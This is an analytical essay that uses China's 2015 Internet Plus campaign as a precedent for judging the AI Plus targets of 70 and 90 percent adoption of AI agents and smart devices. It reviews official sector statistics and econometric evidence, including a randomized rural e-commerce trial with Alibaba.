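# What China's Internet Plus Campaign Suggests About Its AI Agent Targets

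## The two campaigns and what they set out to do

Internet Plus was a Chinese government campaign to integrate the internet with every part of the economy and public services. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in July 2015. In August 2025 the State Council launched a successor for artificial intelligence, AI Plus, with a matching name and much the same policy tools. AI Plus aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. A penetration rate is the share of some population (people, firms or devices) that has or uses a technology.

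A campaign here is a policy that sets a national priority and leaves ministries, local governments and companies to work out the response and largely pay for it. Nobody can tell from the founding document alone what will come of it, so earlier campaigns are better evidence. Internet Plus is the closest precedent for the AI agent campaign. It had the same form, and both dates in its plan, 2018 and 2025, have passed.

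### Internet Plus, 2015

Premier Li Keqiang brought the phrase "Internet Plus" into national policy on 5 March 2015, in one sentence of the premier's annual work report to the legislature. In the text that the Chinese government (2015) published, Li promised an Internet Plus action plan that would bring big data, cloud computing, the mobile internet and the internet of things (machines and objects with network connections) into modern manufacturing. The plan would also encourage e-commerce, industrial networks and internet banking, and guide Chinese internet companies into foreign markets. Li added that the government already had a 40 billion yuan fund for emerging industries and that the country needed to raise more money.

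The motive is fairly clear from the rest of Li's speech, in which he set a growth target of about 7 percent, warned of downward pressure on the economy and listed overcapacity and weak innovation among its problems. In *Pivot to Internet Plus*, Yu Hong (2017) traced the campaign to the 2008 global crisis. Growth built on low-wage exports and heavy investment could not last, and China's leaders wanted an economy that ran on consumption and innovation. Internet business was one of the few areas still growing fast, and private companies ran much of it.

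Four months after the speech, the State Council (2015) issued the plan as "guiding opinions" addressed to every ministry and provincial government. It defined Internet Plus as a "profound integration" of internet innovations with every part of economic and social life, and it named eleven fields of action: entrepreneurship, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, public services, logistics, e-commerce, transport, the environment and artificial intelligence. The plan lists the ministries responsible for each field, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that now leads AI Plus, is listed under all eleven.

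The State Council's plans for finance and public services matter especially for what came later. It supported online lending and wanted orderly growth in ride-hailing. Both businesses run on platforms, online services that match users with one another, such as lenders with borrowers or riders with drivers. The eleventh field also overlapped with much of AI Plus, because in 2015 ministers already wanted artificial intelligence in home appliances, cars, robots and personal devices.

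By 2018, the internet was to become "a major means for providing public services", new online businesses were to drive growth, e-commerce and internet finance were to develop rapidly, and labour productivity was to "increase further". By 2025, an Internet Plus "industrial ecology system" was to be basically complete, and Internet Plus was to be an important force behind innovation and development. None of these general aims has a baseline or a percentage target, for adoption or anything else, so it is impossible to say whether China met them. Any verdict has to rest on what officials and researchers later counted in each sector.

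The State Council was more specific about means. It set up a joint conference of ministries with its own office, promised central budget money for major projects, told departments to buy more cloud services, and encouraged venture funds, bond issues and stock-market listings for internet companies that did not yet make a profit. It also invited trials and demonstration projects. Its closing lines told local governments to "cease blind construction and duplicate investment", which suggests that Beijing expected from the start that localities would duplicate one another's projects.

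### AI Plus, 2025

The founding text of AI Plus is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (Document No. 11), dated 21 August 2025 and released five days later. The NDRC wrote it, according to Matt Sheehan's September 2025 essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* Sheehan studies how China makes AI policy as a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

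The document covers six fields, which are broader than the eleven in the 2015 opinions: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Agriculture and services fall under industry, and schools and health care under livelihoods. The State Council also set out three stages. By 2027 AI is to be deeply integrated with the six fields, and "the penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents "will exceed 70%". By 2030 the rate "will exceed 90%" and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth. By 2035 China is to have become a fully intelligent economy and society, though this aim has no numerical target.

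The English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. Sheehan's summary uses the same term for both dates, and nothing in the surrounding text suggests two different measures. The larger difficulty is that the State Council did not say what population the percentages refer to, and the possible readings differ widely.

The targets cover smart terminals and AI agents, which are rather different things. "Smart terminal" is the official term for a device with built-in AI. The State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans tasks and carries them out with tools, such as changing a train ticket rather than just explaining how, as a chatbot would. Chinese regulators published their own definition of an agent only in May 2026, more than eight months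 after the target was set. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that they define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The three agencies that issued the guidelines, including the NDRC, listed 19 typical uses.

A factory in Nanjing illustrates the most ambitious use of the word "agent". The telecommunications company ZTE has more than 80 agents at work there, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). One reads the next day's production orders at night, works out which materials the lines will need most and has them moved closer before the morning shift. A ZTE vice president put the monthly distance travelled to collect materials at about 160,000 metres, down from more than 400,000. This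 is a company's account of its own showcase, but it describes software that acts. Buying a phone with an AI chip is a much smaller step, and the 70 percent target covers both.

### How a campaign works

Chinese technology campaigns differ from the projects for which Chinese planning is best known abroad. For high-speed rail, central officials drew up the network and state-owned companies mostly built it, at a cost of around $360 billion over a decade. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), an earlier piece by Sheehan, described the national AI plan of 2017 as closer to a "wish list", with hundreds of ideas for what the central government would like local officials to deliver. In English translation, the plan's strategic objectives take up 530 words and its tasks, which range from maritime robots to smart fisheries, take up 6,704.

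By 2025 Sheehan was calling this pattern "call-and-response". The call is a document from the top leadership, such as a State Council plan. Unlike a typical American statute, the plan settles little about who does what, under which authority and with how much money, and its targets are often too vague to measure precisely. Sheehan thinks the targets matter less than the signal they send, which is that the leadership now cares about this technology and will reward people who advance it.

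Local officials first consider what that signal means for their careers. The Communist Party does not publish the criteria it uses to evaluate and promote them, so a topic the State Council openly backs gives them a good chance to stand out. An official who does something visible for the technology can expect better marks and faster promotion, even if something else would have been more useful.

The tools are subsidies, public contracts, tax breaks and pilot projects. After the 2017 plan, an economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each AI firm that set up there. No ministry in Beijing designed these measures. According to MacroPolo, thousands of such projects were under way by early 2018, and together they created demand, data and start-ups.

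Private money comes last, and Sheehan thinks it matters most. The best Chinese start-ups have tended to avoid government contracts because of the paperwork. But investors and founders used to read a big policy document as a sign of where profits would be, and they rushed in. In 2018 Sheehan expected the AI plan to produce tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, and he thought both central leaders and local officials understood this. The waste is part of the design, which rests on a bet that a technology with enough uses will repay the losses overall.

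It is hard to tell how much the call itself achieves. Sheehan watched Internet Plus and the 2017 plan from up close and talked with entrepreneurs, investors and students, and he believes both had a real effect. He also grants that officials sometimes use such policies to claim credit for what was happening anyway. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) were more skeptical. They argued that the government's AI efforts so far were riding a wave of private development already well under way, and that earlier national pushes, for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013, seemed to have petered out. Internet Plus is the campaign people remember, so reasoning from it risks overlooking the calls that got a weak response.

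AI Plus has prompted plans for several sectors. In September 2026 the industry ministry published one for AI in software, with a first stage ending in 2028, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports similar plans for manufacturing, transport and resource recycling, and more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can test AI applications. It also cites an NDRC figure of over 80 percent for the penetration of AI in key industries. Xinhua doesn't define that figure or explain how it was calculated, and the figure covers AI in general, so it does not show that the agent target is close to being met.

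The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, copies the national target of 90 percent adoption for smart terminals and agents into a table of thirteen indicators, with a dash in place of a 2025 starting figure. The table does give starting figures for other indicators, including AI companies (392, to reach a cumulative 1,000 by 2030), "AI Plus" application scenarios (30, to reach 200), and computing capacity, which is to rise fivefold. The plan marks the 90 percent rate as "expected", the weaker of its two categories. The only two binding indicators are a ceiling on illegal information in training data and a minimum pass rate for the content that models generate. To meet its targets, Chongqing offers vouchers for computing power, cheap or free desks for one-person AI companies, and backing for investment funds. Officials can show progress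 on companies and scenarios every year, but it is not obvious what they would report on the adoption rate.

### Why judge the second campaign by the first

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a first estimate before they consider what is special about the new one. Internet Plus is an obvious case to include for AI Plus. The State Council issued both, the NDRC had a leading part in both, and both rely on local governments and private firms with similar incentives to do the work. Sheehan traces the formula of a technology plus a sector to 2015. The record of Internet Plus can show which kinds of adoption came quickly, where money was wasted and which businesses failed, but not how often adoption targets are met, because the campaign's general aims did not include any.

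Two differences complicate the comparison, and specialists disagree about whether they invalidate it. The first is that less money is available. Fiscal revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, according to Rhodium Group figures that Sheehan cites, largely because local governments were earning less from land sales. Chinese AI companies also raised less from investors, with funding falling from about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. A city that could put 8 billion yuan into a fund in 2018 might find that harder now.

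The campaigns also differ in the technology they promote. Internet Plus mostly involved getting people onto online platforms. Millions of restaurants, nail salons and drivers joined WeChat, Meituan or Didi and could take orders and payments there with little change to how they worked. An agent that schedules a warehouse has to fit into the company's data, software and division of labour, which takes skilled staff or a specialist supplier. Sheehan regards this as far harder than joining a platform.

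He also expects such documents to have their largest effect in roughly the first two years after release. That period ended in mid-2017 for Internet Plus and ends in August 2027 for AI Plus, the same year the 70 percent target is due.

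## Official counts of what Internet Plus delivered, sector by sector

The 2015 opinions set no percentage targets, so the numerical targets for Internet Plus come from later plans. In 2016 ministries and the State Council set targets for 2020, mostly for online trade. In January 2022 the government published another set for 2025, which also covered factories. The record for ride-hailing, food delivery and online health care is mostly user counts, and the record for energy is mostly descriptions.

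The day after the AI Plus document came out, the *People's Daily* carried a comparison of the two campaigns by Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the NDRC. Zhang and Huo (2025) wrote that Internet Plus was about "connection", with networks carrying information and businesses reorganising their processes around it. AI, in their view, adds the ability to apply and create knowledge. If Internet Plus was good at connection, adoption should have been fast where households or firms only had to connect to a ready service, and slow where production had to change. Most sectors in the official figures fit this pattern, though a few do not.

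### Shopping, payment, rides and meals

The Chinese government set three different targets for 2020 e-commerce transactions within six months in 2016. In July the Ministry of Commerce aimed for 43.8 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *E-commerce transactions to hit $6.55t by 2020* (2016). In December Caixin's *E-commerce Transaction Value to Hit 40 Trillion Yuan in 2020* (2016) reported a target of 40 trillion yuan from a new five-year plan. A State Council plan for information technology set a target of just over 38 trillion yuan, up from 21.8 trillion in 2015, according to Xinhua's *China's e-commerce transaction value to exceed 38 tln yuan by 2020* (2016). Transactions in 2020 totaled 37.2 trillion yuan, 2 percent below the lowest target and 15 percent below the highest. Official e-commerce series differed at the time, so the 15 percent gap is approximate.

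Online retail, which is mostly household purchases, did much better. It grew from 3.9 trillion yuan in 2015 to 11.8 trillion in 2020, above the 2020 targets of 9.6 trillion in the July plan and 10 trillion in December.

Subtracting retail from the total leaves roughly the trade between companies. That trade grew 42 percent, from about 17.9 trillion yuan in 2015 to 25.4 trillion in 2020, while retail tripled. The December e-commerce plan had implied 30 trillion. By this estimate, the whole shortfall was in trade between companies, but the subtraction is crude because statisticians may not have collected the two totals on the same basis.

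The government's 2025 targets were 17 trillion yuan for online retail and 46 trillion for e-commerce, according to China Daily's *Highlights of the blueprint for China's digital economy in 2021-2025* (2022). Planners knew by then that the market was maturing. Jane Zhang, a reporter at the *South China Morning Post*, calculated that the e-commerce target assumed growth of 23.6 percent over five years, about a third of the pace of the previous five. Online retail still missed its target, growing 8.6 percent in 2025 to 15.97 trillion yuan, 6 percent short.

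The success of the 2020 retail target is weak evidence that the campaign worked. E-commerce had already grown 22.7 percent in 2015, by the series China Daily used, when the Ministry of Commerce called for about 15 percent a year. The newspaper attributed the boom to better logistics and the mobile internet. The WTO's *China's e-commerce development and policy relevance* (2020) traces two decades of growth to infrastructure, mobile phones and finance, and also credits the government's five-year plans with an important role. Because Internet Plus began partway through this growth, national totals don't show how much the campaign added, so economists have compared places that got the policy early with places that did not.

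User counts come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state agency that has surveyed internet use since 1997. It telephones a random sample of residents aged six and over and counts anyone who went online in the past six months as an internet user. The first two columns of the table below come from CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), its 57th report on internet development. The last column is each user count divided by about 1.405 billion, the population implied by CNNIC's figures.

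| Service | Users, December 2025 | Share of internet users | Share of whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment | 1,017 million | 90.3% | 72% |
| Online government services | 940 million | 83.5% | 67% |
| Online shopping | 937 million | 83.2% | 67% |
| Food delivery | 630 million | 56.0% | 45% |
| Ride-hailing | 539 million | 47.9% | 38% |
| Online health care | 411 million | 36.5% | 29% |
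| Online education | 327 million | 29.1% | 23% |

Ten years after the campaign began, only payment had passed 70 percent of the population, and no service in the table had reached 90 percent. AI Plus sets these two thresholds for 2027 and 2030. The internet itself had reached 80.1 percent on this measure. An appendix to the same CNNIC report gives the share of individuals using the internet as 91.8 percent, an estimate the agency prepared for the International Telecommunication Union's indicator, in line with how other countries report it. The two figures are for the same month and differ by about 164 million people, so whether a 90 percent target is met can depend on the measure used.

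Payment is the clearest success of connection. To connect, a shop needs a printed code and a customer needs a phone. People also use the system heavily, and banks alone handled 170 billion mobile payments in the first nine months of 2025.

Many people in China use ride-hailing, but on average they don't use it often. The transport ministry counted 963 million orders in December 2025, and CNNIC's survey put the number of users at 539 million, or fewer than two rides each that month. The number of users has hardly grown since 2023, when it was 528 million. The State Council wanted orderly growth in ride-hailing, and it got that in the narrow sense that the industry is licensed, with 395 companies holding permits. Bike-sharing and online lending, which grew out of the same enthusiasm, went much worse.

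Food delivery gained 37 million users in 2025, a rise of 6.3 percent, but part of that growth came from a subsidy war between delivery platforms. After regulators stepped in, the three largest companies publicly promised on 1 August to stop competing in this way. Online shopping lost about 37 million users in the survey, although its sales rose.

### Government portals and online hospitals

The most definite aim in the 2015 opinions was for the internet to be "a major means" of providing public services by 2018. Online government had 940 million users at the end of 2025 and has met that aim on any ordinary reading. People can now register a newborn or license a new car through a national platform that connects provincial portals, and more than 1.2 billion people can settle medical insurance bills with a code or a face scan.

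The counts of what people can get done online are less impressive. CNNIC found that government websites had 996,000 sections at the end of 2025. Nearly 91 percent of these published official information and another 6 percent carried news, which leaves about 3 percent for handling business online. That share understates online services, because much of this business has moved to apps and the national platform. Still, publishing documents was easier than changing how an office handles an application. Officials also built many apps that few people opened, and a May 2025 rule required agencies to stop vanity projects in online services.

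Sharing data between departments was harder. In 2015, the State Council told governments to remove the data barriers between their own departments and public institutions, but a national regulation on sharing government data took effect only in August 2025. In Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, sharing records between departments cut the number of reports that grassroots staff handle each month from over 100 to about 10. Registering a business move or a marriage in one step also depends on shared records, and the central government had issued 42 such combined procedures by the end of 2025.

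Health care looks similar. The State Council hoped for online appointments, prescriptions and test results, remote diagnosis for small towns, and standards that would let hospitals exchange records. The services patients can reach from a phone spread quickly. JD Health, the medical arm of an online retailer, handles more than 500,000 consultations a day at its internet hospital. But the share of internet users who use online health care rose from 29 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2023 and then slipped back. Hospitals have been slower to accept each other's test results. By December 2025, every province had arranged for hospitals within the same city to do so for more than 200 tests. That is useful but modest after a decade of integration, and it doesn't help patients who travel to a specialist in another city.

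Online education does not fit the pattern, although online lessons are about as ready-made as a service can be and every rural school has a connection. CNNIC counted 420 million users at the end of 2022, the last year of pandemic restrictions, and 327 million three years later. Many people went back to classrooms when they could, so although easy connection explains why a service can spread fast, it does not guarantee that people will keep using it.

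### Factories and the cloud

The State Council called for manufacturers to go well beyond online sales by building smart factories, customising goods at scale, designing and producing jointly with other companies over networks, and earning money from monitoring and maintaining the products they sell. Each of these goals requires a firm to change how it works.

The usual official measure of progress is the penetration rate of industrial internet platforms, which collect data from machines and other factory systems and run software on it, for example to schedule repairs before a machine breaks. The rate was 14.7 percent in 2020, five years after the campaign began. In 2021, 82 percent of China's internet users were shopping online. These are shares of different populations, firms and people, but the difference in pace is clear.

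The government's target for 2025 was 45 percent. In January 2026 the industry ministry set a new target of over 55 percent by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan to boost high-quality development of industrial internet platforms* (2026). These targets suggest, but don't confirm, that the actual 2025 rate was near 45 percent. By the ministry's count, China had more than 340 influential platforms and over 100 million connected machines when the plan was issued. The plan aims for 450 platforms and 120 million machines.

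In December 2024, more than nine years after the opinions, the state-run China Academy of Industrial Internet wrote in its annual economic report, *中国工业互联网产业经济发展报告（2024年）*, that the industrial internet was gradually moving from initial exploration to use at scale. That description is consistent with a slow start. *"AI+" Initiative*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, credits Internet Plus with the boom in the consumer internet but calls its boost to the industrial internet and smart manufacturing insufficient. It adds that China still depends on foreign rivals for industrial software and chips.

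Most of the large figures that officials publish about the industrial internet do not measure how much factories use it. Huanqiu's *工业互联网应用需向纵深拓展* ("Industrial Internet Use Needs to Go Deeper", 2026) put the core industry, meaning the business of supplying the industrial internet, at more than 1.6 trillion yuan in 2025. *中国工业互联网发展成效评估报告(2024年)* (2024), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, presents an index of the industrial internet's results with five dimensions: basic capacity, technical innovation, industry growth, adoption, and the general environment. To spare local governments and companies more paperwork, the researchers used only public data and figures from existing work, so they did not survey factories themselves.

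The drive to move companies to the cloud is even less well documented. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet instead of running one's own machines, and the industry ministry wanted a million more firms to do it by 2020. *Overall Development of the Internet Plus Initiative* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a field-by-field review of the campaign in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, reported that the cloud plan and the building of industrial platforms had accelerated. It gave examples such as Wuhan's plans for smart manufacturing parks, but no national count of firms. Even a national count would be hard to interpret, because a company that rents storage for its accounts and a company that runs its production lines through a cloud system would each add one to the total.

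### What "full coverage" counts

In March 2025 a national political adviser announced that China's industrial internet covered all major industrial categories, as Li Jiaying (2025) reported for China Daily in *China's industrial internet achieves full coverage of all key categories*. In January 2026 Zhang Li, the head of a research institute under the industry ministry, repeated the claim in a trade newspaper, writing in *加快工业互联网平台高质量发展 全面赋能制造业数智化转型* (2026) that platforms covered all 41 of the country's major industrial categories.

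The coverage figure counts industrial categories, such as textiles or car making, and treats a category as covered once platforms are present in it. If each of the 41 categories contained 1,000 factories and one factory in each used a platform, coverage would be 100 percent, but only 0.1 percent of factories would be using one. The real share is far higher, but the official goal for 2025 was 45 percent, so the government did not expect most firms to be using a platform in the year of the announcement. The figure also does not measure whether a factory uses the platform for anything important. A firm could connect one machine to monitor its temperature and run the rest of the plant as before.

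Geographical coverage has the same weakness. *加快平台聚“数”提“智”支撑制造业数智化转型升级* (Li Yun, Wang Ziyi and Mou Huawei, 2026), by three researchers at the ministry's think tank, reports that the platforms' data network reached more than 97 percent of China's prefectures. It also calls for central and local government to work together to break up "data islands", meaning data locked inside one company or system. The coverage figure therefore doesn't show how much useful data is shared.

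Officials can measure how deeply firms use digital technology. The government's 2024 indicators for the digital level of small and medium-sized firms, *中小企业数字化水平评测指标（2024年版）* (2024), separate equipment from its use and results. Assessors first score a firm's network, digital machines, data collection and software. They then score its operations across 16 areas, including product design, process design and marketing, and finally results such as product quality and market performance. A firm that bought sensors but changed nothing else would do well on the first part and badly on the other two. A national rate based on the second and third parts would be a much better guide to what the campaign achieved in manufacturing.

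In 2024 Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (2024) organised an assessment of industrial internet platforms, including those that had received public money between 2021 and 2023 and had passed their final inspection. Experts were to visit the companies, watch them operate the platforms live and question them about finances, use and long-term prospects. This suggests that the city may not have fully trusted its earlier inspections to show whether the platforms were really being used.

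### Farms, power and parcels

Rural online retail rose about sevenfold, from 353 billion yuan in 2015 to 2.56 trillion in 2024, and in 2024 online sales of farm products grew 15.8 percent, twice as fast as online retail as a whole, according to the Ministry of Commerce. Officials and telecoms companies had first built the networks. CNNIC reports that the share of rural people online rose by 37 points over ten years, to 69.5 percent, and that 95 percent of villages now have 5G. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) records that China met its 2025 goals for 5G and gigabit broadband early.

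The record on growing crops is harder to interpret. The opinions called for sensors in fields, automatic irrigation and fertilising, and automatic diagnosis of animal disease. Officials now count more than 100,000 demonstration sites for networked farming and over 1,000 unmanned farms. Demonstration sites are funded to show that a technology works, so there can be many of them even if ordinary farms make little use of it. Li and colleagues wrote in 2020 that models for networked farming were ready to copy, and named the cities that supported them.

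Drones are the exception. Farmers and contractors have sprayed more than 2.1 billion mu (about 140 million hectares) of crops by drone, counting each pass separately. This is a real change in production, and it spread widely, probably because a farmer can hire a drone crew for a morning without buying the machine, learning to fly it or reorganising the farm.

Progress was much more limited in energy. The State Council wanted an "energy internet" in which renewable power, storage and household appliances would have two-way communication with the grid, and people could trade green electricity with one another. In 2020, Li and colleagues reported only that distributed energy networks were gradually taking shape, citing open energy networks begun in Qingdao and Jinan and remote regulation of electricity use in Chengdu. Isolated city projects may be all one should expect after five years in an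 industry of power stations and state-owned grids. A campaign also produces such projects easily, since each gives a local government something to show.

Logistics does not fit the pattern well. Delivering parcels is physical work that no one can do simply by joining a website, so companies had to build warehouses and sorting centres and organise large numbers of couriers. In 2024 China handled more than 5,400 parcels a second, according to the Ministry of Commerce, or about 170 billion in the year. Online shopping drove the expansion because every purchase of goods created a paying customer for delivery, and a courier company could redesign its operations around one repeated task. Production changed quickly because demand was certain and the firms that had to change were the ones that gained.

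The rest of freight has changed more gradually. The best-known measure is logistics costs as a share of GDP, which the opinions were meant to lower by cutting empty truck journeys and tracking goods in storage. The Ministry of Commerce noted in its plan for 2021 to 2025 that this share had fallen steadily. The share also depends on the mix of goods an economy moves, so some of the fall may be unrelated to the internet.

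### The first AI Plus counts

CNNIC's user surveys already cover some of the devices that AI Plus calls smart terminals. At the end of 2025, 27 percent of internet users went online with a wearable device and 21 percent with smart home equipment. Far more users went online by phone, because people were buying phones anyway.

Official counts for generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) have risen much faster. CNNIC found that 42.8 percent of the population had used it in the six months to December 2025, up from 17.7 percent a year before. That is a larger share than for ride-hailing, which has had a decade of support, but it includes anyone who used generative AI at all. Three-quarters of these users ask it questions, which is the simplest form of connection to a ready service.

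The rapid spread of AI among industrial firms probably does not break this pattern. The share of Chinese industrial firms using large AI models or agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to a survey by the research company IDC that CNNIC cites. The government had allowed five years for a similar rise in industrial platforms. Factories are unlikely to have become five times better at changing how they work. A firm can start using a model as soon as an employee drafts a report with it, and the survey counts models and agents together. According to the CNNIC report, 24 percent of industrial uses of large models are in production, compared with 33 percent in research and design and 32 percent in management.

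About 41 percent of people who use generative AI do so through an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device. But phone makers' assistants get an average of only 5.7 minutes of use per user a month, compared with 143 minutes for AI companies' own apps, according to the data company QuestMobile.

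## Experiments and statistical studies of whether the policy caused the gains

To estimate how much of the growth in online trade Internet Plus caused, researchers need to compare places with and without the policy. The comparison is most convincing when the policy is assigned at random. Economists have run one randomized trial, on rural e-commerce. Other studies compare pilot cities or counties with the rest of the country, and one tries to evaluate Internet Plus as a whole.

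### A trial in 100 villages

The economists Victor Couture, Benjamin Faber, Yizhen Gu and Lizhi Liu ran the trial with a company that was opening online shopping points in the countryside. They do not name the company in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2018), but they identify it as Alibaba in their AEA RCT Registry entry, *E-Commerce Integration and Economic Development* (2016). Alibaba wanted to bring its shopping site Taobao to 100,000 villages.

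Alibaba had lists of villages it planned to enter in eight counties of Anhui, Henan and Guizhou provinces. It added five more suitable villages per county at the economists' request. The economists randomly picked 60 of the 432 candidates to receive the programme and 40 to go without it. They surveyed 28 households in each village around the start of 2016, then surveyed the same households and ten more per village a year later.

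Parcel companies did not serve most of these villages, and many residents had never bought or paid for anything online. Alibaba built warehouses near the county towns, paid the full cost of transport to and from the villages, and put a terminal in a central village shop. A manager there helped people order goods or sell their own, and customers could pay cash when a parcel arrived. The villages already had internet access, so the trial measured the effect of adding access to online trade.

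After a year, the programme had led about 14 percent of households to use the new service, and they spent about a seventh of their monthly retail budget through it. Couture and colleagues found no detectable effect on incomes, hours worked, online selling or the number of new businesses. Prices in local shops did not fall either.

A year may be too short for farmers to become online sellers, and a survey could miss a few villagers who did very well. The economists therefore examined Alibaba's records of every parcel sent from about 12,000 villages. Shipments kept growing, but more than two years after the terminal opened, the average village was sending only about ten extra parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in total. Even if each kilogram was worth as much as the average kilogram of Chinese exports, and all of that value became local income, income per head would have risen by at most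 0.17 percent.

The gains went to shoppers. The cost of living for retail goods fell by about 5 percent for households that used the service, but by less than 1 percent on average across all households. Users tended to be younger and richer and to live in more remote villages. Take-up came from the villages that no parcel company had reached before, about 85 percent of the total. Where parcels already came, the terminal and its helper made practically no difference, so delivery seems to have mattered much more than help with using the website.

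Alibaba opened terminals in only 38 of the trial's 60 treatment villages, mainly because candidates turned down the manager's job, and it also opened them in five of the 40 control villages. The economists therefore compared villages by their lottery result, regardless of whether a terminal opened, and then scaled the difference up to reflect how many villages actually got one. They could not judge whether the programme was worth its cost, because Alibaba's and the government's cost figures were confidential. The villages were not typical, since Alibaba chose them for their population and the quality of the person applying to run the shop, which makes the lack of any income gain more telling. By 2018 Alibaba had given the name "Taobao village" to more than 3,000 places with many online sellers, and Couture and colleagues warned governments against basing their expectations on these places.

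Rural Taobao was only loosely connected to Internet Plus. Alibaba announced the programme in October 2014, with 10 billion yuan of investment, according to its *Introduction to Rural Taobao Program*. That was five months before Li Keqiang's speech, so the campaign cannot have started it. In 2015 the State Council called for demonstrations of rural e-commerce and for delivery networks that reached into villages. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chinese e-commerce giant Alibaba connects rural residents to online shopping* (2016) that officials paid to renovate village shops and promoted e-commerce to skeptical farmers. The World Bank's *An example of how private corporations can help end poverty in China* described the programme's outposts as "Internet+" service systems.

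Alibaba opened the terminals in the trial between January and October 2016, well into the campaign. The trial is therefore good evidence on one measure that Internet Plus promoted. It cannot show the campaign's overall effect, because the control villages were under the same national policy.

### Comparing places without a lottery

Chinese ministries rarely choose pilot areas at random, so economists usually study the pilots with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that had a policy with the change in places that did not.

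Suppose online sales in a pilot city rise from 100 million to 160 million yuan over five years, while sales in a similar city outside the pilot rise from 80 million to 120 million. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other city's rise of 40 million from the pilot city's 60 million and estimates the policy's effect at 20 million. Using the pilot city's whole rise would include growth that the other city had without the policy, and comparing final sales would include the pilot city's head start. Many studies use percentage growth rather than yuan amounts, which here is 60 percent against 50 percent, an effect of 10 percentage points.

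The estimate is right only if the pilot city would also have gained 40 million without the policy. If its economy was already growing faster and it would have gained 55 million anyway, the policy added just 5 million and the estimate is four times too large. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy began. This helps, but the groups may still have been about to diverge for other reasons. The policy must also not affect the comparison city. In the villages trial, some residents of control villages shopped at nearby terminals, and without a correction for this the take-up estimate would have been 9 percent instead of 14.

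### Pilot counties, pilot cities and broadband

The closest equivalent to the villages trial is a government programme of rural e-commerce demonstration counties. The finance and commerce ministries began it in July 2014 with 56 counties, giving each 20 million yuan, and later added about 200 counties a year. The programme also started before Internet Plus, which then absorbed it. The "Internet Plus circulation" action plan, which covered retail and distribution, called for 200 such counties with online transactions growing at least 30 percent a year.

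*The Impacts of Rural E-Commerce on County Economic Development* (2025) compares 1,336 demonstration counties with 1,343 others between 2000 and 2021 and estimates a gain in local economic output of about 6.3 percent. *Digital Dividends?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studies the same programme from 2006 to 2022 and estimates that it raised rural household incomes by about 1.3 percent and hardly changed urban ones.

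The two results are hard to reconcile. Some output goes to companies and the state, but a county's economy is unlikely to grow by an extra 6 percent while its rural households gain about 1 percent and its urban households almost nothing. The larger figure is also implausible given how little money was spent. For a county that produces 10 billion yuan a year, 6.3 percent is 630 million yuan a year, more than thirty times the one-off grant to a county in the first round.

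A likelier explanation is how ministries chose the counties. From 2015 to 2019 they gave priority to officially designated poor counties, which were also the focus of other anti-poverty spending, so the estimated effect of e-commerce may include some of the effect of that spending. The 2025 study tries to address this with an instrumental variable, something that influences who gets a policy but affects the outcome only through that policy. With the number of communication facilities as the instrument, the estimate fell from 0.063 to 0.014, with a standard error of 0.020. The new estimate is smaller than its standard error and so statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the study presents it as confirming the main result.

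Wang and Sun's 1.3 percent is easier to believe because the demonstration counties received subsidised training in digital skills and help promoting local farm products, as well as delivery networks like those in the trial. Couture and colleagues had suggested that rural sellers might need business training before they gained much. Wang and Sun also credit the programme with an elevenfold rise in rural online sales between 2014 and 2022. But this is a national total rather than a comparison between counties, so it includes the effects of everything else that raised sales.

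Cities had their own e-commerce demonstration scheme. Yang, Hao and Meng (2024), in *How does the national e-commerce demonstration city pilot policy boost economic growth?*, examined 285 cities from 2005 to 2021 and estimated that demonstration status raised GDP by 4.1 percent. The effect disappeared in cities where the local government intervened heavily in the economy. If that is right, it is a problem for campaigns that depend on local governments to carry them out.

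A third group of studies looks at broadband networks. The government launched its Broadband China strategy in 2013, and the 2015 opinions called for faster progress on it. Pilot cities were named between 2014 and 2016. Wang and Zhang's *The road to change* compared companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges in 116 pilot cities with those in 169 other cities from 2010 to 2020. It found that "digitisation" rose by about 10 percent more in the pilot cities, but that the effect lasted only two years. It measured digitisation by how often a company's annual report used words connected with artificial intelligence, cloud computing and similar technologies. This measure cannot separate companies that adopted the technology from those that only used the words because the government favoured them.

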